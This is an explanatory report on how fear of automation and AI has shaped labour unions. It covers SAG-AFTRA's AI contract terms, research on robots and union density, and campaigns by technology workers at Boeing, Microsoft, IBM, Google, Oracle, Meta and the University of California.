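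Consent protects actors only partly, because a producer can still refuse to hire an actor who does not want to be scanned. SAG-AFTRA told members this in *A.I. Consent* (2024), adding that producers had made such demands before, but less openly. For synthetic performers, the union won only notice and a chance to bargain, not a veto, according to TheWrap's *What SAG-AFTRA's Contract Gives — And Doesn't Give — on AI Protection*.

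In 2026 the union strengthened several of these terms without a strike. The table compares some of them. The 2023 terms come from the booklet, and those for the new contract come from the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). Residuals are payments for the later reuse of a performance.

| Subject | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
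| Synthetic performer in a human role | Notice and a chance to bargain | Producers also state that they do not intend such use unless it brings "significant additional value" |
| Damages over synthetic performers | Money only | Can exceed what a human actor would have earned |
| Replica used to dub an actor into another language | No consent needed | Consent needed for productions that begin filming from July 2027 |
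| Replica that the producer did not create | Consent needed, pay negotiable | Minimum daily rate, and residuals where a human would receive them |
| Performances licensed for AI training | Regular meetings to discuss any payment | Written notice and discussion of certain paid licences |

The studios rejected a proposal that they pay into a union fund each time they used a synthetic performer. People in the industry called it the "Tilly Tax", after the AI-generated character Tilly Norwood. Two studio sources said the payment was unacceptable because such use was still hypothetical, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*. Producers must show that a synthetic performer offers "significant additional value" over a replica of a real, paid actor. The two sides left that phrase undefined, so arbitrators may have to decide what it means. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief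 negotiator, expects the process to take about a month and hopes that the delay and uncertainty will discourage producers from using synthetic performers.

Another new clause bars producers from using an actor's replica during a strike if its use requires consent and the actor could refuse to work. This protects the union's ability to strike, because a studio might otherwise finish a film with replicas of striking actors, much as News International produced newspapers without its printers.

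SAG-AFTRA members approved the contract with 91.42% of the vote (*More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension*, 2026), but only about 19% of eligible members voted. Dalton (2026) reported in *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* that a walkout had never seemed likely. The studios had proposed the four-year term for stability. The AI terms were written in 2026 and are not scheduled for renegotiation until mid-2030, by which time the technology may have changed a lot. Video game performers, who belong to the same union, fought a separate dispute over AI.

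### Industrial robots and union density

Individual disputes show what a union can win for its members, but not how automation affects union membership across an economy. *Robots Replacing Trade Unions* (Agnolin, Anelli and colleagues, 2025) examines that effect in 15 western European countries from 2002 to 2018.

Few of these countries publish union density by region, so the researchers had to estimate it. They used the European Social Survey to calculate how likely different types of people were to belong to a union, given their age, sex, education, occupation, industry and region. They then used census data to find how many people of each type lived in each region. The estimates closely matched separate regional figures from Norway, Finland and Britain.

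The researchers measured a region's exposure to robots like this:

regional exposure = sum over industries of (industry's earlier share of regional jobs × recent increase in robots per worker in that industry nationally)

Suppose car factories once provided 20% of a region's jobs, and the country's car industry adds five robots per 1,000 workers. The car industry then contributes one robot per 1,000 workers to the region's exposure. The measure uses earlier job shares so that the region's response to robots doesn't change its exposure.

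Strong unions might encourage companies to automate, which would make it hard to tell cause from effect. The researchers therefore also predicted exposure to robots from worldwide changes in computer prices and processor performance, combined with how easily robots could replace each industry's workers. By this method, a one-standard-deviation rise in exposure, or 17 more robots per 100,000 workers, reduced union density by 0.344 standard deviations.

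The standard deviation here covers only the variation left after removing national trends and permanent differences between regions, so the reduction is only about 0.18 percentage points, or fewer than two union members per 1,000 workers. Average density was falling by about twice as much every year. A simpler regression that doesn't adjust for cause and effect gives a reduction less than half as large.

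*Robots, restructuring, and union retreat*, published by IZA World of Labor, attributes the fall in union density mainly to changes in where people worked. Robots spread fastest in highly unionised manufacturing, whose share of employment then shrank, while jobs grew in services with fewer union members. The paper found no clear fall in density within the industries that automated.

The study is less informative about whether frightened workers joined unions. Its main model gives each country a single membership trend, so a region's estimated density can differ from that trend almost only when its mix of people and jobs changes. If fear led thousands of workers in one region to join, the model would mostly miss it. The regional result held when the model allowed different trends for different sectors, but that only partly addresses the problem. The estimate for changes within industries is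 also so imprecise that a one-standard-deviation rise in robot use could have raised or lowered density by about one percentage point.

Union density stayed stable within industries because European manufacturers mostly cut jobs by hiring less, and existing staff are more likely than new recruits to be union members. This may be relevant to software, where companies also seem to have reduced junior hiring but have few union members to keep density up.

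*Unions and robots* (Balcázar, 2022) compared US congressional districts between 2004 and 2014. One more robot per 1,000 workers reduced the unionised share of workers by 0.07 percentage points and had no detectable effect on strikes. Balcázar argues that automation makes strikes less costly for employers, and that it gives skilled workers less reason to join a union because they become more productive and can earn more on their own. As that argument predicts, the effects were stronger in districts with more educated workers.

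The size of the US estimate is doubtful, however. Studies of union membership by congressional district commonly rely on reports that unions file with the government. *How Low Can You Go?* (Ahlquist and Thai, 2026) found these reports unreliable for such small areas. Large unions may report members from many places under one address, which can produce local union densities above 100%. When Ahlquist and Thai tried different membership measures in a study of Chinese imports, the estimated effect could even change direction.

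### Whether fear creates new unions

The disputes in printing, docks and film suggest that fear of automation more often gives existing unions something to bargain over than creates new ones. The unions in all three industries were decades old when their members faced automation. The Luddites had no lawful union, and the knitters' society formed during the unrest lasted about two years.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because well-known strikes nearly always involve established unions, and workers who feared a machine but never organised left much less for historians to study. We therefore cannot infer from the comparison how often fear fails to create a union, only that cases where it succeeded are hard to find.

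"Strengthened" also overstates what happened to some existing unions. The New York printers' union protected its members' incomes while their occupation disappeared, and the unions at Wapping lost almost everything. The European robot study also found lower union density. Fear gives union members a reason to fight for better terms, but automation can reduce both the number of members and the damage they can do by striking.

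The US car industry is a partial counterexample. The assembly line replaced much skilled craft work, and car workers built a powerful new union in the 1930s. But they were mainly angry about the speed of the line, harsh foremen and irregular employment, and their breakthrough came after the National Labor Relations Act of 1935. They organised as operators of a technology that had made their jobs worse, not as people it had replaced. Engineers who have to review AI-written code at an exhausting pace may develop similar complaints.

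Existing unions can also take in new groups of workers. SAG-AFTRA's 2026 contract recognises it as the union for choreographers, though the contract summary does not connect this with AI. Software engineers could join an established union, which would give them experienced staff and money from the start.

The printers' bargain is harder for engineers to copy. Local 6 could demand something in return for accepting automation because its contract restricted the new machines. Most engineers have no contract that restricts AI, so a US software company can usually introduce coding agents without asking them. To negotiate such a contract, engineers would first have to win union recognition, and the tools might be in use by then. Film studios also negotiate together, so a rule on AI applies to most of the main competitors at once. An engineers' union at a single company would be asking it to accept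 limits its rivals don't have.

The origins of the Hollywood unions are more encouraging for engineers than the recent strikes. When screenwriters and film actors founded their guilds in 1933, many were well known, negotiated their own contracts and were sometimes very highly paid. Studios had just imposed temporary pay cuts of up to 50% during the Depression, which gave people with very different careers the same complaint. A large round of AI-attributed layoffs could have a similar effect on engineers. Recognition took much longer. The actors won their first contract with the major studios in 1937, after the Supreme Court upheld the new labour law, and the writers waited until the early 1940s.

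## Why programmers rarely unionised before 2018, and the exceptions

Like the founders of the Hollywood guilds, many programmers were well paid and negotiated for themselves, but few programmers joined unions. In Britain, the share of software engineers in unions fell from about 10% in 1996 to 5% in 2000. *Needing a new programme* (Hyman, Lockyer and colleagues, 2004) reports that the number of members stayed just under 10,000 while the occupation doubled in size.

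Cost-cutting led some technical workers to organise at Boeing, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. Of these, only Boeing's engineers won a contract, and they already had a recognised union.

### Reasons for low membership

Programmers could usually solve a problem at work by changing jobs. Hyman and colleagues spent about four months in each of five Scottish software companies between 1999 and 2001, interviewing staff and analysing 288 questionnaires. Few respondents opposed unions on principle, and more than half agreed that people have a right to take industrial action to get a fair deal. But 71% disagreed that independent employee representation was a very important part of any job for them. Many relied on leaving, which Hirschman called exit, or on threatening to leave. One engineer described telling management, "if you don't give me another £5000 I'm going to go".

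Workers who were less satisfied with their jobs were more likely to plan a career elsewhere, but no more likely to value independent representation. If the main obstacle to unionising was that programmers could easily leave for another job, interest in unions should have grown when the job market weakened after 2001. Hyman and colleagues saw no sign of this by late 2003, although their survey had ended two years earlier.

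Short stays also make a traditional union contract less valuable. Hyde's *Employee Organization in Silicon Valley* describes the typical American contract as rewarding seniority, with benefits that build up over a long career at one employer. An engineer who expects to leave within two years would gain little from it.

There is less evidence on whether stock pay discouraged unionising. Shares or options that employees earn over several years give them a personal interest in the share price, and those who leave early usually lose part of the award. Microsoft gave stock options to its permanent staff but not to its long-term temporary workers, and the workers who organised were mainly temporary. The temporary workers also had less job security and worse benefits, so the comparison cannot show how much stock options mattered.

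Apple's employees had a stake in the company's results, but they still protested together in 1990 when management announced a less generous profit-sharing plan. They posted about a thousand messages on an internal bulletin board, and management gave in. Some then formed a group called Employees for One Apple. Most of the members whom researchers interviewed opposed a union, because they did not want outsiders or a union bureaucracy between themselves and their managers.

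Professional identity divided earlier engineers' organisations. By 1957, unions bargained for about 55,000 of the 500,000 engineers in the United States, according to the magazine Science for the People. Some members of the federation Engineers and Scientists of America wanted a national union, while others wanted a professional society that would put bargaining rights "in cold storage". But the same article puts the share in Sweden at over 70%, so engineers can evidently see themselves as professionals and still belong to unions. American engineers may also know little about unions, since *Pathways From Engineering Programs to Labor Unions* (2024) found that engineering degrees teach almost nothing about them.

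Engineers who expect to become managers have another reason not to join a union. In the Scottish survey, people who managed staff or projects cared less about independent representation, but the correlation was only −0.16, so management responsibility accounted for less than 3% of the variation in answers.

Employer opposition probably mattered more. In 2000, 40% of British software workers in the public sector were union members, compared with 8% in the private sector. The jobs were similar, but public employers were much more likely to recognise unions. The chief executive of one of the Scottish companies made it clear that unions were unwelcome, and the company would not let the researchers ask about union membership in their questionnaire.

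Even when a company recognised a union, its programmers were not always enthusiastic about it. Only one company in the study, a software division of a former public telephone utility, recognised a union, and just over half of the respondents there had joined. Half of those members thought the union was ineffective at negotiating pay, and one complained that it spent most of its time trying to sell him insurance.

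Companies with offices in several countries can also move work to places a union does not cover. A US bargaining unit does not include programmers in India, who may have no union of their own. By 2016, IBM probably had more employees in India than in the United States, according to CIO's *IBM union calls it quits*. An international alliance of IBM unions opposed the company's job cuts, but IndustriALL's *IBM CEO abandons Roadmap 2015* describes heavy job losses in the United States and Australia as work moved abroad.

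None of these obstacles makes organising impossible. Silicon Valley's janitors mostly worked for contractors, were easy to replace and often spoke little English. The Service Employees International Union still organised a majority of them, partly through a boycott of Apple and other companies that used the contractors. The janitors had no realistic prospect of a £5,000 raise from a rival employer, which may be why they were more willing than programmers to organise.

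### Engineers' arguments against unions

Engineers who negotiate well worry that a union would replace their individual pay with a fixed scale. "I'd rather represent my views myself," one of the Scottish engineers said. But a union contract can set minimum raises and still let managers pay some people more. In Boeing's 2026 contract with its engineers, annual raises from 2028 to 2030 average 6%. Everyone gets at least 4%, and managers distribute the rest by merit (McIntosh, 2026, *Engineers reach new agreement with Boeing*). The guaranteed minimum protects engineers from the worst outcomes, but the best negotiators could still do better alone.

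Others fear a loss of flexibility. Hyde found that people in Silicon Valley tended to picture a union as a car workers' union, with detailed job descriptions and fixed pay. He suggested construction unions as a better model for temporary staff and perhaps programmers. Construction workers change employers often, and each employer pays into shared funds for their pensions, healthcare and holidays according to the hours they work. Under such a system, an engineer could change jobs without losing benefits. But it needs many employers to take part, and Hyde doubted that Silicon Valley would ever become heavily unionised.

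Engineers also argue that unions slow decisions down. In LeadDev's *The unions are (finally) coming for big tech* (2025), Chandrakanth Puligundla, a technical lead at the retailer Albertsons, said a union could add needless bureaucracy at small startups where staff already had access to the founders, but he considered such companies exceptions. Employees at one of his workplaces discussed forming a union after a series of layoffs. They never formed one, but he said the discussion alone made management more open about contracts and severance.

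### The Boeing engineers' strike of 2000

*SPEEA Union (Society of Professional Engineering Employees in Aerospace)* (Rieder, 2000) reports that several dozen Boeing engineers founded the association in 1944. SPEEA bargained for engineers and technicians and generally had cordial relations with the company. Its only strike before 2000 was a one-day protest in 1993.

Relations worsened after Boeing merged with McDonnell Douglas in 1997. Union leaders thought the merger had brought a culture of cost-cutting that gave engineers less say. In *Prideless In Seattle* (Braham, 2000), engineers named management's declining respect for their skills as a main reason for the strike. The merger had also reduced the union's share of Boeing's engineers and technicians from about 85% to 43%, because McDonnell Douglas was not unionised.

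The immediate dispute was about money. Boeing had given its machinists a bonus and a medical plan with no employee contributions, then offered the engineers no bonus and a less generous plan. Boeing's chief negotiator, Geoff Stamper, later said the machinists' deal was not much better overall, because it lacked the retirement contribution that engineers would get. Fewer than half of the engineers were paying union dues when talks began, and the vote to strike was narrow, but more than 17,000 people walked out on 9 February 2000, according to KNKX's *Boeing engineers' strike in 2000 casts shadow over current talks* (2013). CBS News put the number at 15,000 to 17,000.

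The strike lasted 40 days, although the union had no strike fund. Boeing declared an impasse and imposed the offer that members had rejected, but most strikers stayed out, according to AVweb's *The Boeing Strike*.

The engineers could put pressure on Boeing because it needed their approval to deliver aircraft. Braham explains that specially authorised engineers had to sign off on all aspects of each plane. Some other unions refused to cross the picket lines. Boeing delivered only 27 of the 42 jets due in February, and three in March before the strike ended, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2000). Estimates of total missed deliveries range from at least 15, the same as the February shortfall, to about three dozen.

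The three-year settlement gave engineers raises of 3% a year, and technicians 4% in the first year and 3% in each of the next two. Boeing dropped its demand that they pay part of their health insurance premiums. It also offered bonuses of up to $2,500, mostly tied to aircraft production, whereas the machinists had received an average of $4,400 up front. KNKX overstated the result when it reported that the company gave the strikers everything they wanted, but the approval of more than 70% in both bargaining units suggests that most members were satisfied. By then 13,440 dues-paying members were eligible to vote, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Strikers OK Contract, Return to Work*, so many had probably joined during the dispute.

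The longer-term results were mixed. Some experienced engineers resigned after the strike, but contract talks in 2002, 2005 and 2008 went more smoothly. KNKX's *Did the Boeing engineers' strike of 2000 succeed in the long run?* notes that Boeing still outsourced much of the design and production of its next airliner, the 787, and that the wave of white-collar organising unions had hoped for did not come. Soon after the strike, Boeing also stopped charging its non-union employees for health insurance, so they got the same benefit without joining.

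SPEEA still has enough support to make a strike threat credible. In August 2026, about 64% of voters rejected Boeing's offer and about 88% authorised a strike. Turnout was 92%, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Boeing union rejects contract offer, could go on strike in October*. Within three weeks, Boeing raised its offer of average pay growth over four years from 29.4% to 36.3%, by the union's estimate. KIRO 7's *SPEEA members approve Boeing contracts with 10% raises after rejecting earlier offer* (2026) reported that the professional unit, which has nearly 13,000 engineers and scientists, approved the new offer by 7,895 votes to 3,780. The offer also added a process for telling members about future staffing needs, which may help them plan but does not limit layoffs.

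### WashTech and Microsoft's temporary workers

In the late 1990s, contractors paid by employment agencies made up about 35% of Microsoft's high-tech workforce in Washington State. In a 1999 survey, 63% of them had been at Microsoft for more than a year, which is why people called them "permatemps". They wore orange badges instead of blue ones and needed special permission to attend staff social events, according to *A Discussion of Organizing and Legal Strategies in a High Technology Environment* (van Jaarsveld and Adler, 1999).

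In October 1997, Washington State's labour department announced a plan to end overtime rights for computer professionals earning more than $27.63 an hour. It received 750 messages of protest but went ahead. Organisers used the messages to find supporters, and in March 1998 their group became the Washington Alliance of Technology Workers, or WashTech. It joined the Communications Workers of America (CWA) a few months later.

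WashTech had little prospect of bargaining with Microsoft because the company and the agencies could each claim that the other was the employer. In April 1999, 18 skilled contractors declared themselves a bargaining unit. Microsoft and the agencies refused to recognise it, though Microsoft reduced pay differences within the group and upgraded some job titles. WashTech's president later told Seattle24x7 that Microsoft had sold Sidewalk and TaxSaver, two businesses where temporary workers were seeking to bargain, before either campaign reached an election.

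Microsoft also began to rely less on long-term temporary staff. Some of these workers had sued for the benefits and stock options that regular employees received, and a federal appeals court had ruled that an agency worker could also be Microsoft's employee. Van Jaarsveld and Adler thought the company had responded to both WashTech and the lawsuit, but they could not separate the effects.

WashTech's clearest case of layoffs leading to a union campaign was at DecisionOne, a computer support company. When it planned to lay off 500 people, 18 of them asked WashTech to help them form a bargaining unit. The company argued that the group was not a suitable unit, but the NLRB ruled in the workers' favour. DecisionOne then offered better severance and persuaded them to drop the campaign. The threat of a union helped them leave on better terms, but they did not keep their jobs or get a union contract.

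### Amazon and the dot-com bust

In autumn 2000, customer service workers at Amazon's Seattle site began a union drive with WashTech's help. They were not programmers, and most earned $11 to $13 an hour. Amazon had already laid off 150 people that year and was moving customer service work to North Dakota, West Virginia and Delhi.

In January 2001, Amazon announced more than 1,300 job cuts, including most of the 400 jobs at its Seattle customer service centre. It said that Seattle was its most expensive location and that the union drive had not influenced the decision. According to CWA's *Amazon, Etown Workers Lose Jobs in Dot-Com Slide*, WashTech pointed out that the only customer service centre Amazon had closed was the one where staff were organising. Both statements could be true, and the timing does not prove retaliation.

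Amazon offered 12 weeks' pay and a $500 bonus only to people who promised not to criticise the company. It withdrew that condition after WashTech objected, but the closure went ahead. A similar campaign among 13 customer service workers in San Francisco at the online retailer Etown ended in February 2001, when the company ran out of money and dismissed 101 employees without severance.

### Offshoring and Alliance@IBM

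By 2003, years of layoffs and the movement of programming jobs abroad had revived interest in a high-tech union, according to E-Commerce Times' *Time for a High-Tech Union?*. *High-Tech Workers, Management Strategy, and Globalization* reports that most of the Seattle workers interviewed questioned offshoring, though some accepted it as sensible for the company and thought their own jobs were too complex to move. This concern led to few union contracts. WashTech turned largely to publicity and politics, and later spent years in court challenging US work permits for foreign graduates. A union without bargaining rights can still lobby the government, but campaigning against foreign workers may make it harder to recruit immigrant engineers.

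IBM employees formed their own group, Alliance@IBM, in 1999 after the company announced a change from a traditional pension to a cash-balance plan, which builds up an account for each employee and tends to be worse for people late in their careers. Employees criticised the plan online, and IBM more than doubled the number who could keep their old pension. The company denied that the protest had influenced it. The Register's *IBM union* (2016) instead attributes the Alliance's origins to job cuts and the movement of work overseas.

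The Alliance was also part of the CWA but never won recognition. It published information about layoffs and organised pickets against offshoring, including after IBM cut 2,500 US jobs, according to eWeek's *IBM Union Calls for Pickets to Protest Job Cuts*. During a round of layoffs its website could attract more than 140,000 visitors, but the Alliance never had more than about 400 dues-paying members. Many visitors may have been journalists, former staff or people returning to the site, but the gap suggests that fear of layoffs led many more people to seek information than to join.

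In March 2009, *IBM Layoffs Continue, Could Spur Union Effort* (Taft, 2009) reported expectations that another round of cuts would help the campaign. But membership had fallen to about 200 by January 2016, when the Alliance suspended its organising. The Alliance estimated that IBM had about 71,000 US employees left, down from some 230,000 in the mid-1980s. "There is a lot of fear inside IBM," its coordinator, Lee Conrad, said in *After 16 years, IBM unionizing effort shut down* (Mid-Hudson News, 2016). He said the group had too few people to stop the job cuts.

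### Why the Boeing engineers succeeded

The table compares the main cases.

| Group | Right to bargain | Effect of job losses on the campaign | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing engineers and technicians, 2000 | Yes, before the dispute | No major loss of members during the strike | Three-year contract |
| DecisionOne support staff, 1998 | NLRB accepted the proposed unit | Layoffs prompted the campaign | Better severance, no contract |
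| Microsoft contractors, 1998 onwards | No | Microsoft sold two businesses with campaigns | Some better pay and job titles |
| Amazon customer service, 2000–2001 | No | Closure removed most of the workforce | One severance condition withdrawn |
| Alliance@IBM, 1999–2016 | No | Repeated cuts reduced membership | No recognition |

Cost-cutting gave workers a reason to organise in all these cases, but few of those without a recognised union joined. Boeing's engineers already had a union, so they did not have to build one while losing members to job cuts. They could also delay deliveries of expensive aircraft, whereas Amazon could send customer enquiries to another site. Campaigns without recognition have remained vulnerable to layoffs. Twitter's 2022 cuts fell heavily on teams that included organisers of a union drive, according to Jacobin's *Reckoning With the Failures of Tech Worker Organizing*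 (2026).

The Boeing strike is limited evidence about layoffs, since it was mainly about pay, health insurance and respect. It also took place when workers were scarce, which gave the engineers bargaining power, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *White-collar Boeing strike sends message*. Engineers who organise because of AI layoffs would probably face a weaker job market.

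## How software workers in the United States have organised since 2018

Software workers began to win recognised unions in 2019, when the job market was strong and layoffs were not yet the main complaint. Emily Mazo, a Columbia University researcher who studies collective action in technology, told Tech Policy Press that organising has come in several waves. From about 2014 to 2019, workers mostly protested about government contracts, immigration policy and discrimination. Employers ignored many of these workers and punished others. From 2019 to 2022, workers turned to their own conditions. They shared salary data, demanded that employers take back fired colleagues, and ran union drives. Mazo thinks the current wave is different because repeated layoffs and AI companies' promises to automate programming have made workers feel much less secure.

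### The first unions, 2018 to 2021

In January 2018, engineers at Lanetix, a small San Francisco company that made logistics software, petitioned the NLRB for an election to join the NewsGuild-CWA. The company had recently fired a colleague who had raised complaints. Within about ten days of the petition, Lanetix dismissed all 14 engineers, and no vote took place. The NLRB's lawyers accused the company of illegal retaliation. That November, Lanetix agreed to pay $775,000 to 15 engineers, about $52,000 each on average, which was probably less than half a year's pay for many of them.

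The next group worked in Google's Pittsburgh office but was employed by HCL, an Indian IT company. These contractors wanted better pay and sick leave, and terms closer to those of the Google employees they worked beside. In September 2019 they voted 49 to 24 to join the United Steelworkers. Tech Policy Press calls theirs the first recognised majority union of software engineers in the country, but many of them were data analysts. *The Future of Tech Labor* (Sum, Konvicka and colleagues, 2025) describes it more broadly as the first tech union recognised through the NLRB. NLRB lawyers later accused HCL of moving some of the group's work to Poland because of the union. Members approved a first contract in 2021, nearly two years after the vote.

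At Kickstarter, a crowdfunding company in New York, the union campaign grew out of a dispute in 2018 over a comic called *Always Punch Nazis*. Managers planned to remove the project from the site but changed their minds after staff objected. In September 2019 the company fired two of the union's organisers, though it denied retaliating. Employees voted 46 to 37 for the union in February 2020.

The pandemic then reduced the number of new Kickstarter projects, and about 40% of the staff left that spring through layoffs and buyouts. Dannel Jurado, one of the union's organisers, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The future of white-collar work may be unionized* that the union negotiated much better terms than was usual in the industry, with up to six months' severance pay and health cover. Members did not approve a contract until 2022, but the union's election win had already obliged the company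 to negotiate.

Glitch, a New York company whose website let people build and share small web applications, voluntarily recognised its staff's union without an election in March 2020, after about 90% of eligible employees had signed up. Two months later, Glitch cut 18 jobs, about a third of its workforce. The remaining members won a contract in early 2021 that mainly secured their existing benefits and required the company to have a good reason for dismissing anyone.

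The Alphabet Workers Union began in January 2021 with just over 200 members. Its founders had taken part in protests about military contracts, sexual harassment and the treatment of colleagues who spoke out. They formed a minority union so that employees and contractors could both join from the start.

Some contractors also sought the right to bargain, but they were easy to remove. Fortune (2023) reported the union's complaint about Google Help, where the proposed bargaining unit consisted of 118 writers, designers and launch coordinators. More than 70% of them learned in July 2023 that they would lose their jobs. The union alleged illegal retaliation, while Google said that an agency, Accenture, employed them. The remaining workers voted 26 to 2 for the union that November. Contractors who worked on YouTube Music in Texas had voted 41 to 0 to unionise in April 2023. They lost their jobs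 the following February, when their agency's contract with Google ended.

### The Google job-security campaign

Google decided in January 2023 to cut 12,000 jobs. By March, almost 1,400 of its permanent employees had signed an open letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to Fortune (2023). They asked Google to freeze hiring, seek volunteers before forcing anyone out, give laid-off colleagues priority for vacancies, and let people finish parental or bereavement leave they had already begun.

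In KQED's *4,500 Google Employees Demand Job Security Amid Big Tech Layoffs* (2026), the union's president, Parul Koul, dates the present campaign to those layoffs. The campaign formally started later. Alphabet Workers Union's *Googlers for Job Security* contains the petition, which members drew up after forums in August 2024 and launched inside the company in January 2025. The petition originally made three demands, and the union added the fourth in autumn 2025 to help employees on visas, who may have only a few months to find a new employer before they must leave the country.

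| Demand | What employees want | Position by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed severance | At least the package that Google offered in January 2023 | Not met |
| Buyouts before layoffs | Voluntary exits, on at least those terms, before any forced ones | Offered in many divisions, but not guaranteed |
| No rating quotas | Performance ratings that do not have to fit a set distribution | Google denies that it forces ratings to fit one |
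| Severance as leave | A choice to stay on the payroll for longer instead of taking a lump sum | Not met |

The petition had more than 400 signatures at its launch and over 2,000 when the union first delivered it in April 2025. It had about 2,800 by February 2026 and 4,500 by 16 July, when dozens of employees took it to Google's headquarters in Mountain View. Support grew much faster in 2026 than in most of 2025. The July total is only about 2.4% of Google's worldwide workforce of more than 190,000, but the petition is aimed at staff in the United States and Canada, where the share must be higher.

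Pichai did not meet the group. KQED reported that union leaders had a productive conversation with a member of his staff, while TechSpot reported that the group found closed doors and got little response beyond a promise to pass on the petition.

Buyouts are the campaign's main success. Google first offered voluntary exit packages to a large division on 30 January 2025, 23 days after the petition appeared, and had offered them to more than 70,000 employees by April 2026, according to the Alphabet Workers Union. The union quotes Pichai as saying that the company introduced them after listening to employees. That statement is better evidence of influence than the timing, since Google may have planned the first offer before the petition appeared. But companies also have their own reasons to prefer buyouts, which cause less resentment than layoffs and can reduce the risk of lawsuits. The petition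 may have led Google to choose a method it was already considering.

A buyout does not guarantee that everyone who wants to stay can. The Alphabet Workers Union (2026) acknowledged that one round of offers in the Platforms and Devices division still ended in a smaller number of compulsory layoffs. KQED cites TechCrunch reporting that Google let go of 1,500 to 3,000 engineers in the first part of 2026. Because Google has signed no contract, it can stop offering buyouts at any time.

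Dan Freedman, a Google engineer and union member, told Tech Policy Press that conversations about organising had doubled in a year. Freedman described pressure to get more done with AI tools that did not work well, at a time when engineers had fewer other job options. The union wants to settle how Google handles job cuts before making what Freedman called "more powerful demands".

### Oracle's laid-off workers

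Some Oracle employees organised after they lost their jobs. On 31 March 2026 the company told thousands of people that it was dismissing them. Some later claimed they had helped to train AI systems before their dismissal. A group of them wrote a letter with help from the Tech Workers Coalition, a network of activists, and What We Will, a new organisation for technology workers affected by AI.

The *Letter from Current and Former Oracle Employees of Oracle* (2026) asked for 16 weeks' pay plus two weeks for each year of service. According to the workers, Oracle's plan provided four weeks plus one for each year. Someone who had been there for ten years would therefore get 14 weeks under the company's plan and 36 under theirs. They also asked Oracle to:

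- give them any shares due to vest within six months of their departure
- pay for six months of health insurance, whether or not they signed a severance agreement
- pay for 60 days' notice separately from severance, including for people whom it had classified as remote workers
- keep employees on H-1B visas, which tie skilled foreign workers to an employer, on the payroll until at least 1 June
- drop non-compete terms and narrow the legal claims that departing staff had to give up
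- check whether it had wrongly dismissed people with disabilities or on medical leave
- provide six months of help with finding work, or $5,000 for retraining.

The letter set a deadline of 21 April. It had more than 200 confirmed signatories at one stage, and Tech Policy Press later put the number at over 600. According to the workers' petition, *Support Oracle Workers in Securing Fair Severance* (2026), Oracle replied on the day of the deadline that it would discuss concerns only with individuals. More than 268 people then committed to sending individual letters at the same time. Tech Policy Press reported that the letters changed nothing. One organiser described sending requests through an online system and getting replies from unnamed human resources staff who gave no explanation.

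The workers had little bargaining power because they had already left and could not strike or slow down a product. They could refuse to sign Oracle's severance agreement, threaten legal action or embarrass the company, but anyone who refused to sign risked losing severance pay. Oracle has remained strict about shares. Free Press Journal's *Oracle Caps Severance At 26 Weeks As Layoffs Sweep India Operations* (2026) reports that staff lost their unvested stock in layoffs that extended to India, where severance depends on length of service, up to a cap of 26 weeks.

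Even so, the layoffs brought people in several countries who had not organised before into a chat group with hundreds of members. Kaitlin Cort, who founded What We Will, said most people who now approach the organisation are interested in forming a union, which was not true earlier. Because the organisation exists to help such people, their interest does not show what engineers in general think.

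### Meta's petition against recording computer use

Meta told its employees in April 2026 that it would record their keystrokes and mouse movements to teach AI models how people use computers. Staff could not opt out. On 12 May, flyers appeared in at least five of its US offices, including in meeting rooms and on vending machines. They directed people to a petition that cited the legal right to organise over working conditions, according to Engadget's *Meta employees are protesting the company's mouse tracking program*. Staff in London began a separate union drive.

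Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data* (2026) reported that more than 1,800 Meta employees eventually signed the petition. They worried that the software tracking their activity would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details. Some also feared that they were producing the training data for their own replacements. The petition began shortly before Meta's large layoffs in May, so those cuts did not cause it, but staff had been through earlier rounds and some expected more.

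In June, Meta let people pause the recording for up to 30 minutes, which the organisers said was not enough. Later that month it suspended the whole programme. The immediate reason was a security failure that had left the recorded data open to staff across the company, as *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (Washenko, 2026) reported. The petition probably helped bring about the 30-minute pause, and it may have made the programme harder to restart. Meta says that taking part would be optional if it restarted the programme. The employees got most of what they wanted for now, but without a union or any binding commitment.

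### The University of California

Workers at the University of California took a much more conventional route by joining a union the university already recognised. University Professional and Technical Employees (UPTE) bargained for about 6,300 of the university's IT staff, and in May 2026 another 2,100 who did similar work outside the bargaining unit joined it. The unit then had 8,400 people, making it, as far as the union knows, the largest tech union in the country. The New York Times Tech Guild, the best-known union of engineers at a private employer, has just over 700 members.

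Max Belasco, a systems analyst and union officer, describes the campaign in *We Just Formed the Largest Tech Union in America* (Belasco, 2026). Organisers held hundreds of conversations at work and online, and knocked on hundreds of front doors. In a union survey, 65% of respondents said the university was asking them to take on extra work because of staff shortages, and only 22% felt secure in their jobs. Some worried that the university would use AI instead of filling the vacancies. The union ran the survey during a recruitment drive, so unhappy workers may have been more likely to respond.

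Part of the motive for organising was the gap between union and non-union colleagues. In Jacobin's *Unions Can Save Tech Workers and Tech Work* (2026), Belasco recalls leaving a union position for a new job title that the university presented as a promotion. Colleagues who stayed in the union caught up on pay within a year and paid less for healthcare. Engineers at private software companies can rarely make this comparison, because few have unionised colleagues doing the same work.

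Belasco says the contract also includes "protections against unilateral layoffs" and the ability to bargain over the use of AI, which the 2,100 did not have. It limits the university's freedom to act alone but does not ban layoffs. Jacobin reports that members gave these protections as one of their reasons for joining.

The legal route was easier too. The NLRB has no authority over state employers, so the union filed with California's Public Employment Relations Board on 21 May. California lets a union add jobs to an existing public-sector unit by showing that a majority of the workers in those jobs have signed up, without the election campaign that gives a private employer weeks to argue against the union. Jacobin reports that the 2,100 workers voted to join, but Belasco describes signing people up and submitting the paperwork.

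This case is the best example of job insecurity leading software workers towards a contract that limits layoffs. It is also very unusual, because an established union ran the campaign, the contract already existed, and the employer was a public body that cannot easily move its work abroad or sell the division. Even so, expansion was slow. UPTE was already trying to organise IT staff when Dan Russell, the local union's president, joined the university in 2012.

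### Wikimedia

The Wikimedia Foundation, the San Francisco non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, refused a similar request from its staff. On 20 July 2026 its US employees asked it to recognise Wiki Workers United, which is part of the CWA. A large majority had signed cards in support. It was their third attempt to form a union.

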